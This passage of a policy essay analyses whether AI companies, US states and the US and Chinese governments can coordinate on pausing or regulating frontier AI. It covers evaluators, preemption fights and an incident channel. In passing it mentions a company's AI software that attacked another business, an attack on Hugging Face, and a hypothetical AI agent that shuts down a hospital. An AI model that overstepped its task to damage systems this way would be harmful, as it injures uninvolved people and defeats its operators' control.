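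These decisions delayed the companies, and they weaken the claim that frontier developers are under too much competitive pressure to stop. But each company was responding to problems with its own systems or tests, and did not ask its rivals to stop too. A business whose software has just attacked another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop, whatever its competitors do. The pauses are therefore evidence that self-interest produces some restraint by default, but much weaker evidence that rivals can agree on further restraint.

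The companies came closer to an agreement in September. An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* had appeared in July, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

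A company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by pausing, but evaluators could make a pause easier to agree on. Someone who works inside a laboratory may be able to tell whether a large training run is under way. In an assurance game, that could give rivals the confidence they need to pause, if the evaluators are allowed to tell them what they see. Companies may resist this, as states resist arms inspectors, because an evaluator who can confirm a pause may also learn trade secrets.

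On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of the five developers and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips those developers use. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and none of those terms limits how fast a company may train or release models. By the test of depth, the accord probably committed Anthropic and OpenAI to little that was new, since both had already promised to admit outside evaluators. It may have committed the others to more.

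In April, Grace (2026) wrote in *An easy coordination problem?* that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Hassabis would probably agree on a pause if they really tried. She thought they could persuade the other people they needed and work out how to check on one another. Those people include the leader of China, and she asked whether it was really impossible to sway him with reason or incentives.

By September, three of the four had publicly endorsed pacing the technology, and Hassabis had said in January that he would probably support a pause if everyone joined. This supports Grace's view that agreement in principle is easy. But her list leaves out Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models. The others have agreed to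 be monitored, which is much easier than agreeing to slow down.

Grace could reply that they still haven't tried. A company could test this by making a specific written offer, such as to stop training models above a stated size on a stated date if four named rivals did the same and let evaluators confirm it. If the rivals accepted and kept to it, the obstacle was probably a lack of trust or effort. If they praised the idea but refused, even with good checks, they probably preferred to race.

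### Rules across competing jurisdictions

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws without waiting for Congress. There is little sign that American states are keeping their rules loose to attract companies from one another. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. California and New York adopted the same compute threshold without a central body coordinating them.

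When states did retreat, the visible pressure came from the federal government and companies. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

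Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, but died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". But such pressure doesn't always work. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

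The main conflict is therefore over whether the federal government should override the states:

| Date | Federal move | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Lawsuits and political pressure, but no change in federal statute |
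| June 2026 | A three-year freeze, in a bipartisan House draft | 203 state legislators from 42 states objected to such a freeze |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules displace conflicting state laws | EPIC replied that the agency had no such power |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | One of its two sponsors began rewriting it in November to protect stricter state laws |

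Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June draft. The draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, later introduced the FRONTIER Act. In November, Trahan proposed turning the bill's limit on state laws into a floor, so that states could have stricter rules but not weaker ones.

A floor limits a race to the bottom, because no state can attract companies by setting weaker rules than the floor allows. It doesn't give companies the single rulebook they want, since California could still require more than Texas. CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster adoption of AI that CCIA assumes would follow.

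Both sides say they would accept a national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a debate in which CCIA's head asked for one consistent approach and EPIC's director asked Congress to match the strongest state protections. They resemble the two friends with different favourite coffee shops, except that many state legislators would rather have no federal law than one that cancelled theirs. Fiefia, who plans to bring back his bill, objected even to a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

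The November 2026 elections changed the bargaining over a federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. These majorities are short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto, so a federal law would still need some Republican support and probably the president's signature. Obernolte had not accepted Trahan's changes by the end of November.

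Checking is easier here than in the other two problems because a state cannot secretly weaken a published law, but it is harder to know whether a company has reported every incident. The rewritten FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. These duties could cost developers much more than publishing a safety plan, and Congress has not yet passed any of them.

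Competition between countries looks more like the textbook race to the bottom, and no legislature can set minimum standards for all of them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House report by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), describes how the European Union moved from safety towards "competitiveness" under pressure from industry and for fear of an American backlash. The British government promised to regulate AI, then concentrated on attracting American investment.

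### An agreement between the United States and China

*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks. On 25 September, at the end of a summit in Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

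*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American statement said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese one said "in November". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article from Taiwan, later gave the date as 27 November. Whether the meeting took place remains unconfirmed.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads the dialogue for the United States, said they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this was not in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese account mentioned human control of AI but no military limits. The American government has not explained whether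 a person would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment, to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control.

None of this has visibly required either side to give anything up. Neither government has agreed to slow its companies down, and competition over chips has intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in foreign data centres. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

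The incident channel could still be useful, because each government often has its own reasons to use it. Suppose an AI agent from one country accidentally shuts down a hospital in the other, and admitting this would do the first country 1 unit of harm through embarrassment. If it stays silent, there is a 5 per cent chance that the other side mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates, doing it 100 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is 5 units, so the first country is better off giving a warning, if the other side believes it. If the chance of a misunderstanding were only 0.5 per cent, it would be better off saying nothing. Governments may therefore report the most dangerous accidents without being forced to, but hide smaller ones from which both sides could learn how these systems fail.

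The country that suffers a break-in may also discover it without help, which makes concealing it riskier. But a government can only pass on what its companies tell it. The technology consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries first need rules that make major companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree which incidents are serious enough to share. The dispute over the FRONTIER Act matters to diplomats too, because a national reporting law would give the US government incidents to report through the channel.

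A pause in development would be much harder to check. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to its confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or to its training processes. Tracking chips is also slow. American officials were investigating in 2025 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, had smuggled restricted chips to China, but did not put it on a trade blacklist until November 2026. An agreement could give inspectors powers that these officials lacked, but investigations this slow would be of little use if the response window were only a few months.

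Bessent described a more modest next step. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges reveal less than inspections and could help both sides agree on what counts as dangerous.

### Why the two governments have not agreed on more

Some writers doubt that mistrust is the main obstacle. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that safety advocates are wrong to treat international governance as a coordination problem that a clever enough treaty could solve to everyone's satisfaction, because the large powers don't want what such a treaty would give them. The United States can regulate its own companies if it chooses to, and needs little from other countries.

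An invented example shows when this would be true. Suppose a race has a 25 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, and the United States expects to win 80 per cent of the time if it ends safely. Winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. The United States then expects 0.6 − 0.25*C* from racing. An agreement to share the benefits equally would give it 0.5, so it prefers to race if *C* is below 0.4, however much it trusts China. If *C* is above 0.4, both countries would do better with the agreement, and they have a coordination problem.

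Even when *C* is below 0.4, an unequal agreement could suit both countries. At *C* = 0.2, the United States expects 0.55 from a race and China expects 0.10, so both would gain from a 60:40 split. Leicht's argument therefore holds only if the governments are also unwilling or unable to make such bargains. Leicht supports this by pointing out that the United States has become reluctant to make even small concessions to its allies. China might also refuse to accept permanent second place.

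Leicht expects international governance to be narrow, transactional and mostly reactive. The talks of 2026 fit that description well, since they began inside trade negotiations and produced a channel for emergencies. Leicht's main precedent is the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with one risk from one country and won support from rivals, but did not last.

Wilkinson and colleagues also think the incentives are wrong, but expect a crisis to change them more fundamentally. A disaster shortens the time for decisions and makes them harder to block. Their examples include the Chernobyl accident, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter rules for banks. They admit that a crisis can produce bad rules or, as with Covid-19, a disjointed response. They therefore recommend using the time before a crisis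 to prepare treaty texts, emergency powers and ways to shut models down. Leicht gives similar advice and warns that leaders who negotiate in a hurry can repeat the mistakes of the Treaty of Versailles.

The attack on Hugging Face was a small test of this idea. Within about eleven weeks, the two governments agreed on the incident channel and the companies signed the White House accord. But we don't know that the attack caused either, and neither puts a binding limit on AI development. Supporters of the theory can say that the attack was too minor to count as a crisis, but unless they state in advance how large a crisis has to be, no failure to agree can count against it.

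Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. In their four-world model, a mutual pause becomes possible once states are afraid enough of losing control of AI, and they argue that this fear is growing. More than 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI that November, and several governments then set up safety institutes. In 2025 polling, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

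This shows that many people are worried, but not that governments are growing more worried. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and the polls asked different questions, so they can't establish a trend. President Trump has since revoked the 2023 US executive order that the paper counts as a sign of rising concern. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and ran some of the polls.

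More recent evidence is mixed. Lau and colleagues cite a November 2026 exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice of candidate, but some of them may have been thinking about local building projects. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching.

Leicht also explains why rising concern could make agreement harder. Negotiations take years, and each time a government becomes more alarmed it may reopen what its officials have already settled. The EU's AI Act almost failed this way when AI became politically important midway through negotiations. Something similar may be happening to the FRONTIER Act, since Trahan is rewriting a bipartisan compromise after an election in which AI was an issue.

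Different evidence would support each view:

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Grace: the people in charge have not really tried | A specific offer to pause soon leads to an agreement | Rivals refuse such offers even when they could check compliance |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: only a crisis is likely to break the deadlock | Binding limits follow a severe incident, after years without any | Governments agree on binding limits without a crisis, or still refuse after a severe one |
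| Leicht: the large powers do not want a general agreement | One side refuses costly limits even when the other offers full inspection | Both accept broad and costly limits before a disaster |
| Roussel and colleagues: growing fear makes a pause more likely | Officials' estimates of the danger rise, and their governments give something up | The estimates rise, but the governments speed up |

An offer of full inspection would be especially informative about why a government refuses to pause. A government that refused only because it feared cheating should be interested in the offer, while one that expected to win the race would not be. A government might also reject the offer for fear of exposing military secrets, so the inspections would have to let both sides protect them.

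### Where each problem lies

Each group of rivals faces easier and harder problems. The table places five of these problems below the middle range (likely to be solved by default), inside it or above it (out of reach). The chances of success by the end of 2028 are rough judgements that fit the events so far, not forecasts from a model. The last column uses the *P*(1 − *P*) rule to show the value of a small improvement as a share of its value at a 50% chance of success.

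| Problem | Place | Chance of success | Value of a small improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside the leading American companies | At the lower edge or below | 70–95% | 19–84% |
| A working incident channel between the United States and China | Inside, towards the easy end | 50–90% | 36–100% |
| A federal minimum standard for frontier AI | Inside | 30–70% | 84–100% |
| A mutual slowdown by the leading American companies | Inside, towards the hard end | 5–40% | 19–96% |
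| A verified pause by the United States and China | Above, for now | 0.1–5% | 0.4–19% |

Uncertainty matters least for the federal standard, because a small improvement has close to its maximum value whether the standard's chance is 30, 50 or 70 per cent. For the verified pause, the same improvement is worth almost 50 times as much at the upper end of the range as at the lower end, so the stakes would have to be almost 50 times higher to make the work equally worthwhile at the lower end.

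The slowdown among companies is the hardest problem to classify. If the five developers are in an assurance game, evaluators and a clear offer might be enough, and 40 per cent could be too low. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will probably need a law with penalties, and Congress has not even agreed on a minimum standard for reporting. A law that bound all five would not cover their Chinese competitors, which would give the companies and their government a reason to resist it.

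Rules that match across countries are probably harder to achieve than a federal standard, but the retreat in Europe and Britain is too recent to show by how much. A serious accident could quickly change any of these estimates. The estimate for the pause would probably change the most, because a pause depends most on how much the two governments fear the technology. An accident could also convince each government that it must build the most powerful systems before its rival, and then even an incident channel might be hard to keep open.
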